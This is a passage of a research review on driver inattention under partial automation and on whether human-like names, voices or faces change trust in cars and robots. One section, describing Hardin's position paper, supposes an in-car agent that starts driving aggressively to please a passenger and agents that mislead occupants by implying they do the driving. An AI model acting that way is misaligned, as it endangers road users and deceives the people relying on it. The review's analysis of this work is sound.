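The finding on gaze is the firmest. The effect is of medium size and did not differ reliably between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had published only the favourable results. Drivers looked less at the road and mirrors (0.62) and more at the instrument panel and other places away from the road (0.40 for the other places). Looking at the panel may be appropriate, because it shows whether the automation is on. The effect was stronger in samples with more men. Standardised effects like these cannot be converted directly into seconds of looking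 away, let alone crashes.

Workload did not change on average. Detection tasks and similar behavioural tests showed slightly higher workload under automation (0.13), but only two of the eight studies that used them found a clear effect on their own. One of the two was the Utah team's experiment, so the pooled figure is hardly independent support for that team's result. Drivers themselves rated manual driving as considerably harder than automated driving (0.58) when they had a side task in both modes, and about equally hard when they had none. The lack of a consistent drop in workload is a problem for Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking attention.

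The evidence on side activities is weaker than the average suggests. Most of the effect comes from three simulator studies, and the interval for studies on real roads includes zero. There were also signs that small studies with no effect had gone unpublished. However, most of the road studies would have had trouble detecting distraction, because researchers had restricted phone use or were watching the drivers, which discourages texting.

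Studies that observed drivers for longer, without an experimenter present, had mixed results. Noble and others, whose work is among the 41 papers, followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, they looked away more often and for longer, and were more likely to browse on a phone, but side activities did not increase overall. Dunn and others studied two samples, and found that drivers were more distracted with Level 2 automation than without it in the sample of 30 people, but not in the sample of 120.

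Experience may explain some of these disagreements. In two of the pooled studies, with 32 and 23 drivers, only people who already knew the technology did more side tasks when the car was steering. Vasta and Biondi suspect that experienced drivers trust the system too much. They also suggest that drivers look around to fend off boredom. Both explanations could be true, but they would call for different remedies, since telling drivers about the car's limits would not relieve their boredom.

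### What simulators can add

Simulators let researchers give every driver the same traffic and test car failures safely. Eddine and others used one to study where drivers look when they watch the road less. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024), 27 people drove past roadside billboards and later tried to recognise them. They recognised an average of 4.43 billboards after driving manually and 6 after driving with automation. Of the billboards they had looked at, they recognised about 50% after driving manually and 70% after driving with automation.

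So the drivers were taking in more of what they saw beside the road. This too is hard to reconcile with Young and Stanton's theory, since these drivers apparently had attention left over and used it on advertisements. But they also looked at the billboards for longer, which would help anyone remember them.

A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested whether a briefing of about five minutes could keep first-time users alert. The 55 participants had no hands-on experience of Level 2 automation. Twenty heard only the basics, as in a typical owner's manual, 15 also learned how the system senses the road and controls the car, and 20 learned mainly about its limits. After a practice drive, everyone supervised the automation for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway, until the car in front braked harder than the automation could handle and an alarm sounded for the driver to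 take over.

| Briefing | People | Trust before briefing (0–100) | Trust after practice | Trust after main drive | Median takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics only | 20 | 58.5 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
| How the system works | 15 | 50.7 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Where its limits lie | 20 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in all three groups, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how it rose. Most of the increase came by the end of the practice drive, a short trip on a straight road where nothing went wrong. People who had just heard about the system's limits were no more cautious in their ratings than the others. With 15 to 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the briefing, but probably not a large one.

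Participants whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. The correlation was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), so the two measures shared about 9% of their variation. This does not show that trust made people's minds wander. Those who daydreamed may have rated the car more highly because they noticed that nothing bad came of it, or an easygoing temperament may lead to both. Participants also gave both the final trust rating and the estimate of mind-wandering just after the emergency, and they had to judge 15 minutes of their own thoughts from memory.

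The group taught how the system works took over faster than the group taught about its limits, but not reliably faster than the group told only the basics. One person in the basics group took 22.9 seconds. People who reported more mind-wandering looked between the mirrors and the road in a less orderly way, but orderly scanning did not predict a faster takeover. An alarm had sounded, and a driver can respond promptly to an alarm without having watched anything beforehand.

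Two simulator experiments at the Technical University of Munich, published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2026, removed the alarm. In total, 45 people drove a 25-minute city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The car steered, controlled its speed, and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A camera triggered a warning if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach, and the experimenter asked people to make themselves comfortable and imagine driving home after a busy day.

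For 22 of the participants, the automation handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, five times in each drive and gave four seconds' notice before it switched off. About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and carried on towards a construction barrier. The display still showed the system as active and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, a driver who was watching had nearly six seconds from the sign to the barrier.

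Of the 22 people whose car had never reached a limit, 19 intervened only after passing the sign, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two hit the obstacle. Of the 23 who were used to handovers, 15 intervened only after passing the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one hit the obstacle. They also trusted the car less and reacted faster. The difference fits the 1993 cockpit simulation, in which people watched automation more closely when they had reason to doubt it. But the researchers ran the two experiments about six months apart and did not assign people to them at random, and a difference of one collision is too small to show an effect on its own.

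The experiments cannot show that five drives made people worse at responding, because nobody faced the barrier on the first day. Nobody drove the route manually either, so we don't know how many people would have braked late for the same barrier while driving themselves. The gaze data help only a little, because participants in both experiments looked away from the road around 20% of the time from the first drive to the last. Single glances seemed to get longer among those who never met a limit, but the researchers did not test this statistically. The camera's warnings may well have kept the total steady while people learned how long they could look away without setting them off.

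### When trust and behaviour come apart

The Japanese and Munich experiments recorded both trust and behaviour, but treating one as a stand-in for the other can mislead. Petkac, Sato and colleagues show why in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025). They analysed videos of 25 people who went through eight near-collisions in a driving simulator. The simulated car behaved identically for everyone, but the researchers gave different instructions. They told some participants to watch the road with their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, as at Level 2, and the rest only to be ready to take over on request, as at Level 3.

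The Level 2 and Level 3 groups reported similar trust on two questionnaires, but the Level 2 group held their hands higher. On a five-point scale from hands in the lap to a hand at the top of the wheel, the Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45. Following earlier research, Petkac and colleagues take a high hand position as a sign of low trust, and they conclude that behaviour can reveal distrust that questionnaires miss.

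A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 group kept their hands on the wheel because the experimenter told them to. The instructions changed how much drivers relied on the automation, but not how much they trusted it. Hand position also didn't consistently match individual drivers' reported trust. In the only clear correlation, Level 3 drivers who held the wheel higher reported less distrust, the opposite of what was expected. So the experiment shows that stated trust and behaviour can differ, but it gives little reason to think that hand position measures trust.

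The same gap appeared outside the laboratory in the Utah project, where trust in automated systems did not predict how people judged the automation or how attentive they said they were. Drivers also report less inattention than some of the video evidence shows. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021) surveyed users of Level 2 cars online. It found that 79% said they always monitor the road when driving manually, compared with 62% when using the automation. Only 1% said they never monitor it with the automation on. Some may have given the answer they knew to be correct, and people are bad at reporting their own lapses.

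For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers and identified reduced engagement in driving as one of four recurring themes. Another was a loss of skill. One man said his wife could no longer reverse into a space properly when the garage lent her a car without a camera. Interviews are better for explaining habits than for measuring how common they are. Many of the examples also concern parking aids and warnings, and some of the drivers had hardly used the systems in their cars, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about cars that steer themselves.

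### Older cars and newer ones

Much of the road evidence comes from cars that are now several years old. The Volvo trials used a 2017 model, and the papers that Vasta and Biondi pooled go back to 2012. Cars of that generation generally checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel but not where they were looking, so a driver could pass this check with one hand while reading a phone in the other.

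A 2024 United Nations regulation changes what counts as a lapse in newly approved systems of this class. It requires them to detect when a driver looks away, and it allows drivers to let go of the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. In such a car, the twelvefold increase in hands-free driving in the Volvo trial would be permitted use. Findings about gaze apply better to these cars, because a Level 2 driver still has to watch the road. But a car that warns drivers after five seconds of looking away will probably produce different habits from one that never warns them, as the steady 20% in Munich suggests.

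The Volvo, Utah and Lohani results come mainly from motorways, where traffic flows one way and there are no pedestrians. Systems such as MB.Drive Assist Pro now handle city junctions too. Of these studies, the Munich simulator study comes closest to showing how drivers behave on such routes, but its participants were mostly young men, who may not be typical of the people who buy these cars. As the systems improve, they will reach their limits less often, so drivers will get less of the experience that seems to have made half of the Munich participants quicker to act.

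## Why would a name, a voice or a face change how far people trust a machine?

In the simulator experiments, drivers came to trust the car as they watched it drive without trouble. A name, a voice or a face might raise trust before the car has gone anywhere, without making it drive any better. The usual explanation is that such a cue leads people to attribute a mind to the machine, which makes it seem competent, so they trust it more and leave more to it. A driver might hear a calm voice that says "I", begin to think of the car as somebody who knows the road, feel safe and pick up their phone.

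People can take any of these steps without taking the next, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| From cue to mind | Random groups use the same machine with and without the cue, then say what it can think, intend or feel |
| From mind to competence | People who attribute more of a mind to the machine expect it to do its job better, and did not infer the mind from seeing it do the job well |
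| From competence to trust | People become more willing to depend on a machine when researchers make it seem more able |
| From trust to reliance | Glances, checks or accepted advice change along with the questionnaire scores |

Even if all four steps are real, the cue's effect on reliance may be small. Suppose a cue raises the attribution of mind by half a standard deviation, and the effect at each of the three later steps is half the size of the one before. The cue then changes reliance by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations, well below what researchers usually call a small effect. This calculation assumes that the cue affects reliance only through these steps, but it may also work in other ways, since people may like a pleasant voice and a voice can give them useful information.

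### What makes people see a mind in a machine

In 2007, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors make people anthropomorphize. People know more about humans than about anything else, and they apply this knowledge to whatever looks or sounds human. They want to predict and control what happens around them, and treating a thing as if it had intentions can help. They also want company.

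An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, describes some of the experiments behind the theory. People who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire attributed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so its owner has to get up. When researchers made people feel lonely, they saw animals as more sympathetic and considerate. People also anthropomorphized products more when the products behaved unpredictably. Brain scans showed activity in the areas people use to think about other people's minds.

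If this theory is right, the same face should affect people differently. A care home resident who has few visitors may see a talking robot as a companion, while a busy carer sees it as equipment. The finding about unpredictability doesn't fit the four-step explanation well, though. A car that brakes for no visible reason should seem more like it has a mind, but it also gives the driver a good reason to trust it less.

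The kind of mind people perceive in a machine also matters. In a 2007 survey, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot, on capacities such as making plans and feeling pain. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency (planning, memory and self-control) and experience (feelings such as hunger, fear and joy). People gave the robot some agency but hardly any experience. *Psychology of Robots and AI*, a chapter from Kurt Gray's laboratory, treats perceived minds as the key feature of agents, including machines.

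Only agency has much to do with driving. A dashboard character that looks delighted when the driver gets in suggests experience, but a machine that could feel delight might still be bad at noticing a stopped lorry. A carmaker could therefore give people the impression of a mind without making the car seem more capable.

People may also respond socially to a machine without thinking it has a mind. In experiments Nass and colleagues published in 1994, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings. Nass attributed this to people applying social rules out of habit, with little thought. If so, a voice could make drivers trust a car more even if they insist it is only a machine, and a questionnaire asking whether they think the car has a mind would miss the effect.

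This finding may not hold as widely now. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent replication with familiar desktop computers that found narrower evidence for it and suggested that novelty plays a part. If so, an owner may treat a talking dashboard less like a person after a year than in the first week, and an hour-long experiment would overstate the lasting effect.

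The evidence that human-like cues make people see a mind in a machine is mixed. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), human-like design led people to see AI as more human-like, but its effects on engagement varied and its effects on trust differed around the world. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a 2025 thesis from Lund University, compared robots, chatbots and voice assistants and found that people perceived much the same mind in them whatever their human-like traits. Both results may be true, because someone can find a machine more human-like in manner without believing that it thinks.

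### Does a machine with a mind seem more competent?

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites research in which human-like voices and faces made AI systems seem more competent and warmer. It separates cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds. Only cognitive trust gives a driver a reason to look away from the road, because a car's apparent kindness is not evidence of how well it brakes. Affection may still make the driver less inclined to check.

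Mao and colleagues found signs that human likeness mainly affects trust in a machine's good intentions, rather than in its ability. They showed 270 American Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it, then asked how intelligent and person-like the assistant seemed and how far they trusted it. People who found it more person-like also tended to believe that it had their interests at heart, even after the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed. The standardised coefficient was 0.34, where 0 means no association, compared with 0.02 for belief in the assistant's ability.

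These are associations between answers to a single survey, so it is unclear which came first. People who found the assistant more intelligent also found it more person-like, but they may have inferred a mind from its competence rather than the reverse. The assistant was also a plain text panel that scored only 2.6 out of 7 for human likeness, so a face might have a larger effect.

*Humans vs. Robots* compared pointing by a human hand with pointing by other agents in an experiment with 106 people. The type of agent accounted for 26% of the variation in how human-like the agent seemed, but made no reliable difference to how intelligent it seemed. The experiment therefore did not support the idea that people think a machine more competent when they see it as having a mind, though pointing gives an agent little chance to show intelligence.

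There is better evidence that people trust a robot more when it seems competent. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot playing a shell game, in which a player has to follow a hidden object as the cups move. They trusted the robot more when it played well, partly because they perceived it as more competent. Making the robot more human-like did not strengthen this effect. However, the more and less human-like versions were the same robot with the same appearance, so the difference between them may have been too small to show an effect.

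### Does stated trust change what people do?

Across many experiments, human-like cues raise the trust people report. *Talking body* summarises a meta-analysis of 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, which found a medium positive effect on trust. Another meta-analysis, with 108 samples and about 11,000 people, also found a positive effect for robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. These averages are the best evidence that the cues matter, but they can't show whether people trust a machine more because they perceive a mind in it.

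The effect on behaviour is less consistent. Kulms and Kopp gave people advice from agents that they perceived as a computer, a virtual character or a human. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), participants reported more trust in the more human-like agents, but whether they followed the advice depended mainly on how good it was. That is reassuring when people can judge the quality of advice, but less so for a driver who has had fifty trouble-free hours, because a car can seem reliable until it fails.

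*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports a similar result from a simple air traffic simulation. People did not reliably trust a more human-like agent more, as measured by whether they accepted its recommendations, though the researchers wondered whether its avatar had been human-like enough. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, also found mixed results. In one experiment it covers, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, describing an adviser as more human had an effect on whether people took its advice, but the effect appeared only when the analysis accounted for how competent the adviser seemed.

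But human-like behaviour can sometimes affect decisions. In the two experiments of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats in a simulated task and decided whether to kill. They followed a robot's advice even though it was random. They trusted the robot modestly more when it interacted in a more human-like way, but its physical presence made little difference compared with seeing it on a screen. People followed the advice more if they thought the robot was intelligent, which fits the idea that perceived competence leads to reliance. The setting also made it hard to check the robot's advice.

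### Trust after mistakes

Human-like cues may matter most once a machine has begun to fail. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice was good at first and gradually became less reliable. People's trust held up better when the agent was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain. This difference largely disappeared when the agents also behaved as people do to repair trust after a mistake. A machine's behaviour after an error, such as apologising, may therefore matter more than how human it looks.

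Trust that survives a machine's errors is only good if the machine still deserves it. If the bed sensor catches nine falls in ten, a carer is right to keep expecting that rate after one miss, and a friendly voice that stops the carer from muting the handset could prevent harm. If a fault then reduces the rate to five in ten, the same trust becomes overreliance. In de Visser's experiments the advice was getting worse, so the people whose trust fell least were the slowest to adjust to the decline.

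*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) tested the idea again with a vocabulary task and could not confirm the effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, heard an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The agent was a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and every participant worked with all four. The share of correct recommendations dropped from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50%, and finally to zero.

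Trust fell in different ways for the different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that any of them was resilient. Perhaps no agent can keep people's trust once all its advice is wrong. The task also differed from the original, so this finding does not refute de Visser's result. Resilience remains possible, but designers can't count on it. *Talking body* cites some support for resilience from an experiment in which an agent with an audible smile in its voice gained more trust and kept it, even when people had evidence that it was untrustworthy.

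### When human likeness lowers trust

Human-like cues can also lead people to expect more from a machine than it can do. Someone who talks to a car as they would to a person may expect it to understand a half-finished sentence, remember yesterday's complaint and know why it just braked, which they wouldn't expect from a row of buttons. If the car then misunderstands a simple request, the driver may trust it less than if it had never spoken.

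The same reasoning suggests that a modest appearance can protect trust. In *Who Is to Blame?*, people played a game with various virtual agents that failed at their joint task. Afterwards, they trusted a dog-like agent most, possibly because they had expected little of it. But people had trusted all the agents about equally before the game, which counts against this explanation. The paper notes this and suggests that the film introducing the agents was too short for people to judge them.

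When a human-like machine makes a mistake, the theory of disappointed expectations predicts that people will lose more trust in it than in a less human-like one, while the theory of trust resilience predicts that they will lose less. The theories may apply to different situations. If the machine's performance declines gradually, as in de Visser's experiments, people may have time to make excuses for an agent they like. They may not have that time if it makes a serious mistake right after a confident introduction. Neither theory predicts how human-like a machine has to be before its errors disappoint people more than they endear it to them.

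INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* gives another reason why a perceived mind could reduce trust. People dislike betrayal, and a machine that seems to make its own decisions can apparently betray them in a way a tool cannot. People also hold such a machine more responsible for what it does. If it seems to have little agency, their trust depends more on whoever designed it.

The best-known account of a reversal is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Mori proposed in 1970. As machines come to look more human, people feel more affinity with them, but when a machine looks almost but not quite human, affinity drops sharply and people find it eerie. Affinity recovers only when the machine is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

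Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, and consider an experiment by Mathur and Reichling perhaps the strongest evidence of a link. People looked at pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to the almost-human faces that others had found unlikeable. The same pattern appeared with faces the researchers had composed digitally.

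Overall, the evidence is more mixed. Of the 53 studies, 41 tested whether eeriness or a related reaction affected trust. Seventeen found a direct effect, 24 found one that depended on or worked through another factor, and ten found none, with some studies counted twice. The reviewers also accepted each paper's own claim to have found an uncanny valley. Forty-six studies relied entirely on what people said. None measured trust through behaviour while people interacted with an agent, so we know more about how people react to photographs of robots than about how they respond to living with one.

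Age may affect how people respond to a care robot's face. In a study by Tu and others, 255 people rated robot faces online. Younger and middle-aged adults trusted the nearly human faces less. People aged 60 to 87 trusted faces more the more human they looked, with no drop for the nearly human ones. If this also holds for real robots, an almost-human machine could put off a young carer but gain an older resident's trust.

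The uncanny valley is probably a minor concern in today's cars. Characters such as a cartoon bulldog and a ball with two eyes look little like humans. Their voices are more human-like, but Alipour and colleagues cite a study in which even the most human-like speech did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust.

### When the voice is not the driver

In a car, the agent that talks is usually separate from the software that drives, so a driver impressed by the conversation may trust the wrong system. Hardin's position paper distinguishes three degrees of integration between the agent and the driving software.

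With no integration, the agent can only guess why the car acts as it does. Hardin's example is LINGO-1, a system from the British company Wayve that explains a car's driving from the outside, though it has no human-like form. With partial integration, the driving software provides some information about its decisions, such as a map of which parts of the scene influenced them, and the agent turns this into an answer. Researchers have done this with text and speech, but not yet with a human-like agent. With full integration, the agent is part of the driving model and can influence what the car does.

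Integrating the agent more closely with the driving system should make its explanations more accurate, but it could also let the agent make the driving more dangerous. Hardin imagines a passenger who complains that the car is too cautious, and an agent that responds by driving more aggressively and cutting off other traffic. A separate agent can't change the driving, though it can still mislead people about it. Hardin argues that, for now, such an agent should be more honest about its abilities and limits.

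Hardin compares an agent that speaks as if it were driving to a person who takes credit for someone else's work. People who do this can lose others' trust, but Hardin leaves open whether occupants who learned the truth about an agent would feel similarly betrayed. The paper proposes an experiment in which people ride with agents of each kind, researchers tell some of them how the agent is connected to the driving software, and everyone reports trust and perceived risk before and after. This would test whether learning the truth lowers trust. The researchers would also need to track where people looked to find out whether they had been overrelying.

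One possible remedy is to give each system its own voice. *Beyond Voice Assistants* (2024), a study of a social robot in manually driven cars, cites a recommendation to use different agents for automated driving, for entertainment and communication, and for maintenance. Drivers could then judge each one separately, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See described.

Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger (2022) tested the idea in *Beyond the Halo*. The "halo" is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality influence how we judge the others. ADAPT Centre's *New Research Investigates Multi-Agent Speech Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of one voice for the automated driving system and another for the infotainment system. In the experiment, participants supervised a Level 2 car while they read and talked with the speech agents. Wintersberger published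 another article on the same experiment in 2023, so the two publications are not independent tests.

Separate voices did not produce the expected improvement in calibration, either in the trust questionnaires or in the records of how people monitored and drove the car. Participants distinguished well between the systems anyway, although earlier studies had suggested that drivers find this difficult. They based their trust mostly on how the automation drove.

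Hardin concludes from this result that separate agents probably won't solve the problem alone. He may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence, because people who already tell the systems apart have little to gain from a second voice. The agents also had no faces or bodies, and participants could watch the car's driving throughout. Months of good conversation with an expressive character might blur the distinction even if a short session does not. A driver who keeps the two systems apart still has to judge the driving software, which may be reliable in some places and not in others. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) points out that no driver will encounter every situation while learning how a car behaves.

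Mao and colleagues also tested whether a good impression spreads within a single assistant. They randomly varied whether the panel beside the Reddit post offered only a summary or also topic tags and a fact-check. Ninety percent of people correctly noted whether it had one function or several, and those who saw three rated it as more versatile (a standardised coefficient of 0.40). The extra functions raised perceived intelligence only slightly (0.13), and this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They had no reliable effect on how humanlike the assistant seemed or on trust in its ability, honesty or good intentions.

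On this evidence, people who hear that NOMI can operate 3,000 vehicle functions may think it more versatile without trusting it more. But the Reddit users saw one panel once, could hardly test it and risked nothing if it was wrong. People who believed the assistant was versatile tended to find it intelligent, whichever version they saw, so using it for longer might have a larger effect than hearing a list of its functions.

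Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers cars in which one conversational agent gives route advice, explains hazards and helps the driver take back control. Because the agent uses the same voice and memory of past conversations for all three, the driver may find it harder to tell these abilities apart. Good route advice might then lead someone to rely more on the car's driving, though Feng presents this as "a mechanism to investigate", not as a known effect. A driver could equally welcome the directions but refuse to let the car handle a difficult junction.

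Feng also raises the possibility that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore a person's confidence before anybody has fixed the fault. This would be a form of de Visser's trust resilience in which the agent talks to the person but other software made the mistake.

Feng recommends testing whether trust in the agent's advice carries over to the car's driving by varying the quality of each separately, while the agent looks and sounds the same. In the simplest version, some people would get good directions and others bad ones, and within each group the car would drive well for half and badly for the rest. If, among people whose car drove badly, those with good directions watched the road less than those with bad directions, trust in the directions would have spread to the driving.

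## Does a human-like voice or face raise trust in a self-driving car?

Researchers have tested this mostly in driving simulators and with videos, and the results favour human-like cues less than the general research on robots would suggest. The best-known experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), did find that such cues raised trust. The researchers had predicted that people would trust an automated car more if it seemed to have a mind, much as a passenger would prefer a taxi driver who is thinking about the traffic to one who isn't.

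### A car called Iris

The researchers randomly assigned 100 participants, whose average age was 26, to one of three simulated cars. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. The third group had the same automated car, but the researchers called it Iris and referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice delivered nearly the same script.

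Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each and rated the car after the first. Four questions measured how much of a mind they attributed to it: how smart it was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. Eight questions measured stated trust, including how safe people would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it.

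At the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car on its right side. The researchers had made this crash almost impossible to avoid, and only one person, who was driving by hand, avoided it. They recorded how much each person's heart rate rose afterwards, and had 42 students watch videos and rate how startled each person looked. They reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they combined the two measures into a score they called behavioural trust.

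The table shows the results as standardised effect sizes. A positive number means a higher score in the car named first.

| Measure | Iris compared with plain automated car | Plain automated car compared with driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| Liking | no reliable difference (p = .55) | 0.67 |
| Stated trust | no reliable difference (p = .14) | 0.98 |
| Calm after the crash ("behavioural trust") | 0.68 | no reliable difference (p = .56) |
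| Overall trust | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.44 | 1.29 |

### Was it trust?

Overall trust was an average of the eight questions and two reactions to the crash, heart rate and startle. It was higher for Iris than for the plain automated car (p = .02), but the eight questions alone showed no significant difference, so the result depends on the two reactions. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that people with Iris reported more trust, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust* repeats this, but it is true only in comparison with people who drove by hand.

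Iris may still have raised stated trust by an amount too small for this experiment to detect. Stated trust was 1.29 standard deviations higher with Iris than when driving by hand, and 0.98 higher with the plain automated car, which implies a gap of about 0.3 between the two automated cars. With roughly 33 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of that size less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 175 people in each group.

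Calmness after a crash is a doubtful measure of trust. People in the plain automated car reported trusting it far more than people who drove by hand reported trusting theirs, yet they were no calmer when it crashed. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated, at 0.28. Someone who trusts a car completely might be more startled by a crash than someone who was braced for one. Neither heart rate nor startle measures reliance in the sense used here, which is leaving a task to the machine.

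Another problem is that people in both automated cars heard a human voice. In the plain car, the experimenter read out the instructions, so the researchers did not compare a talking car with a silent one. Hearing a stranger read instructions may make people feel observed, which could affect their heart rate whatever they think of the car. The other car had a name, a gender and a recorded voice, and any of these could have caused the difference.

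Waytz and colleagues also reported that perceived mind statistically explained the differences in trust. However, they placed all three cars on a single scale, with driving by hand at 0, the plain automated car at 1 and Iris at 2, so the result reflects the large difference between driving and being driven as well as the smaller one between the two automated cars. The questions about mind are also a problem. Asking whether a car can anticipate events and plan a route is close to asking whether it drives well, so people who answer yes may simply think the car is competent.

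### Blame and looking away

For the blame score, people rated how responsible the car, its designers and its maker were for the crash. They also imagined the same crash in the real world and rated how strongly they felt the car should be destroyed and its engineer and maker punished. They blamed the plain automated car much more than the ordinary one, which is unsurprising because the ordinary car had made no decisions. They blamed Iris less than the plain automated car (p = .03).

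The researchers' explanation is that a driver who seems competent looks blameless when somebody else causes a crash. It applies only to such crashes. If Iris had steered into the other vehicle, its apparent mind might have led people to blame it more, since they tend to hold a machine more responsible when it seems to make its own decisions.

The experiment's closest measure of overreliance was how long people looked away from the simulator during the second course, which the researchers timed from the videos. People in both automated cars looked away less than 3% of the time. Both groups were so rarely distracted that Iris could hardly have reduced it, and six minutes in an unfamiliar car may be too short for people to relax. Drivers in the Munich simulator, who had longer trips and a tablet within reach, looked away around 20% of the time.

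### A virtual driver that resembles the participant

Verberne, Ham and Midden, at Eindhoven University of Technology, asked whether people trust a virtual driver more if it resembles them. In their 2015 experiment, 111 participants met an on-screen agent called Bob, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*. For half of them, Bob's face was an equal blend of a photograph of the participant's face and a standard male face, and his head movements and driving goals, such as comfort or speed, matched the participant's own. The others met a Bob who had not been adapted to them.

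The researchers measured trust in two ways. In an investment game, participants decided how many credits to give Bob, who received three times that number and chose how many to return. The two groups gave similar amounts. Participants also used a driving simulator, where they planned routes with Bob's help, let him drive, and said whether they trusted him to do so. Participants with the similar Bob trusted him more as a driver and were less concerned about their physical safety.

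People may have been responding to Bob's driving goals, which would explain the difference between the two tests. A passenger who dislikes speeding has a good reason to prefer a driver who also dislikes it, but a driver's dislike of speeding is little evidence of whether he will return money. Alternatively, similarity may affect what people say more than what they do when they have something to lose. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the face, the movements and the goals all changed together. It shows that people trust some virtual drivers more than others, but since every participant saw a face, it can't show whether people trust a car with a face more than one without.

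### Heads, bodies and holograms

*Driving With Agents* (2022) tested the form of the agent more directly, though in cars that people drove by hand. In a simulator in China, 116 people with an average age of 23 drove for about ten minutes while they asked an assistant to find music, change the route and send a message. An experimenter secretly controlled its replies. The assistant had either just a head or a full body, and it appeared either on a screen or as an object on the dashboard. Its voice and facial expressions were the same in all four versions.

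People trusted the full figure less when it was on the dashboard than when it was on the screen. Average cognitive trust, meaning belief that the system was credible and accurate, was 5.90 out of 7 on the dashboard and 6.38 on the screen. For the head, the averages were 6.31 and 6.10, which did not differ reliably. Neither having a full body nor being physically present made a reliable difference by itself. People also felt less in control with the full figure on the dashboard (5.50) than on the screen (6.13), and this statistically accounted for the difference in trust. The paper suggests that a small human figure on the dashboard feels like someone who wants to take over the driving.

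That interpretation goes further than the data. The questions about control and trust concerned the information system, so they do not show what people thought of the car's driving. Trust was also near the top of the scale in every version, which left little room for any design to raise it. How steadily people kept to their lane did not differ between versions. The experiment gives no sign of a benefit or a drawback for a product like NOMI, which is a physical head without a body.

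In *Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (2023), Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues tested three versions of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove on a motorway while people played a smartphone game, and it sometimes signalled them to take back control. The first version used displays, alert tones and seat vibrations. The second added a voice, and the third added both a voice and a three-dimensional character shown as a hologram in the cockpit.

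Before training, the trust rating was 7 for the plain car and 6 for each of the other two. The assistants are unlikely to have caused this difference, because participants first got to know the interfaces during training. The groups probably differed from the start. By the end, the ratings were 8 for the plain car and 7.5 for each of the other two, with no reliable difference between them.

People who found their car more human-like also trusted it more. But the three versions did not differ reliably in how human-like people found them, even though one had a talking hologram and another only made sounds. The correlation must therefore come largely from differences between people or from their experience of the drive. Perhaps people who are pleased with the car rate it highly on everything, including how human it seems. Researchers who only surveyed people about both would find the same correlation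 and could easily mistake it for an effect of the design.

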